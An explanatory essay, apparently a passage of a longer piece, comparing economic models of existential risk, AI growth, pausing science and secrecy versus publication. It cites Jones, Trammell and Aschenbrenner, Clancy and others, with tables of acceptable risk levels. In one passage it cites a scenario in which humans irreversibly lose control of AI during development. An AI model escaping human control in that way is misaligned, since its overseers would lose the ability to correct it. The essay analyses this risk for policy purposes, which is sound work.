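If θ is 1, a year of life is worth 6 + ln(C), where C is consumption as a multiple of today's level. This value reaches 10 only when C is 55, which takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is one in three. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is already 12% in the first year, and for either value of θ society should not use the AI at all.

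Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk worth accepting to raise growth from 2% to 10%, or to make consumption unlimited. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| θ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

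When θ is 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk, because consumption can give people only a limited amount of well-being. Longer life justifies a much larger risk, because people are then exchanging one risk of death for another.

Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk in this model. With θ at 2 and unlimited consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer. In a simpler example from Jones, the same number of people are born each year. Doubling how long they live doubles total well-being, so a planner who maximises that total would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

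This conclusion is strange for a bequest because it treats longer lives for later generations, if they exist, as compensation for an even chance that they won't. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that this would justify more caution.

Society may also be able to make AI safer before using it. Jones suggests that delay could be best while the risk is still falling, and his 2025 slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, list a later paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk. A blog post extending his model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, originally used faulty code to work out when to pause. An August 2025 correction reported that pausing is best in some of the cases.

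*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows the kind of figures people were using in 2026. Its scenario takes from the AI Futures Project a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control during 18 months of full-speed development. That exceeds every limit in the table except 93%. The risk falls to 8% if the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops at full speed while doing more safety work. This assumes the least productive safety research for which the plan still works. Under the plan, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. With θ at 2, an 8% risk would still be too high to accept for faster growth alone, but it would be acceptable if AI halved the death rate. These figures rest on judgements, since nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

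### Getting through the dangerous period sooner

Jones assumes that stopping technological progress is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that existing technology may already be dangerous. If it is, a society that stops advancing has to live with that danger indefinitely.

Suppose existing weapons create a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe until better defences arrive in 100 years. The chance of a catastrophe before then is about 9.5%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the defences arrive in 50 years and the chance falls to 4.9%. If technology stops, the chance is 63% after 1,000 years and keeps rising. Faster progress may raise the risk in particular years, but it reduces the number of years people spend at each level of technology.

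This argument works only if technology eventually becomes safe enough for the yearly risk of catastrophe to fall towards zero. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain at any speed, and going faster may bring it sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect the risk to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Risk first rises with technology and then falls as people can afford more protection, a pattern pollution has followed in some countries.

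In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if θ is above 1. If θ is 1 or less, people always value extra consumption too highly to reduce the risk quickly enough. Jones's calculation uses the same property, because people who value extra consumption less are less willing to gamble their lives for it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also simulate a world where the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1% today and the chance of long-term survival is 65%. Jumping ahead ten years in technological progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is modest, but it comes with higher consumption, so in this model there is no conflict between getting richer and staying safe.

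### When speed makes things worse

Some risk comes from making new discoveries rather than living with old ones. If each risky experiment has the same chance of causing a disaster whenever it takes place, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. But if doing many at once makes each more dangerous, perhaps because inspectors cannot keep up, faster science increases the total risk.

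For example, suppose that at the current speed, the whole dangerous period carries a 5% risk, partly from existing technology and partly from new discoveries. Doubling the speed halves the risk from existing technology because the period is shorter. Suppose it also doubles the total risk from discoveries. Adding the two gives approximately:

| Speed | If existing technology causes 4 of the 5 points | If discoveries cause 4 of the 5 points |
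|---|---|---|
| Half | 8.5% | 4% |
| Current | 5% | 5% |
| Double | 4% | 8.5% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the rate of technological growth with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate remains positive as long as existing technology carries any risk. But that is not always a reason to speed up, because the best speed can be positive and still be slower than the current one. In the last column of the table, it is half the current speed. 2PM is therefore too quick to conclude that slowing progress usually makes civilisation less likely to survive.

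The argument also assumes that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where danger grows with technology while protection improves on a fixed schedule. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, where t is the number of years from now, and protection scales the risk by 1/(1 + t)², the total risk over all time is finite. If technology instead grows as (1 + t)^1.5 and protection stays on the same schedule, the total is infinite and a catastrophe becomes certain. Publishing a method of attack is much closer to this example than to faster progress in general, so their main result cannot justify a particular release.

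Slowing one technology can help for the same reason. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes how pausing the development of stronger models gives safety research time to catch up. If a laboratory uses the pause only to serve customers, its existing models remain dangerous and nobody learns how to make the next ones safer.

Finally, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that somebody chooses the best balance between consumption and safety for society. A commenter in a forum discussion of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that risk depends on market structure and institutions as well as the technology. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2* criticises the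 earlier draft's risk equation as a vast simplification with little empirical evidence.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result, and they cite work arguing that current policy is far from ideal. The objection about rivalry seems especially strong for AI, because companies and countries have reasons to race now, before any future wealth makes them more careful.

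### Separating open knowledge from secret knowledge

All these models treat knowledge as one quantity. In Clancy's model, the world either does a year of science or does not. In Jones's, it chooses how long to use AI, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's has a single level of technology. A technique that one company keeps secret counts the same as one that everyone can use. The models can therefore compare discovering more with discovering less, but they can't compare publishing a discovery with keeping it secret.

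Clancy's calculation can be extended to make that comparison. Suppose scientists do a full year of research but keep the results secret for a time. Let f be the share of the year's benefits lost to secrecy, and q the number of years by which secrecy shortens the dangerous period. A complete pause loses all the benefits and, in Clancy's model, avoids one dangerous year, so f and q are both 1. With secrecy instead of a pause, his break-even value for the future is multiplied by f/q.

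| Assumption | f | q | Break-even, superforecasters | Break-even, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pause | 1 | 1 | 19,000 years | 95 years |
| Secrets are hard to rediscover | 0.2 | 0.5 | 7,600 years | 38 years |
| Others soon rediscover them | 0.2 | 0.05 | 76,000 years | 380 years |

Secrecy is better than publication if the future is worth more than the break-even value. Secrecy is therefore easier to justify than a pause when it preserves most of the benefits and delays the danger for a long time, and harder to justify when other people soon make the same discoveries. Celera's restrictions reduced later research on the genes they covered by a share close to the 0.2 used for f, but f could be very different for science as a whole.

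The value of q can even be negative. If secrecy delays the danger by six months but delays the defences that end it by a year, people spend six months longer in danger. To estimate q, a model would need separate stocks of open and secret knowledge, and a rate at which secrets leak or other people rediscover them. In its idea production equation, most researchers could build only on the open stock, while those who held the secrets could use both. The model would also need estimates of how much each stock helps attackers and defenders.

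The model would also need two separate yearly risks of catastrophe, one for disasters that publication makes possible and one for a company or government using a secret technique to take permanent control.

Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that efforts to separate secret science from open science succeeded for "perhaps half a decade" at most. Five years could still matter enormously if researchers used them to finish a defence that prevented an extinction.
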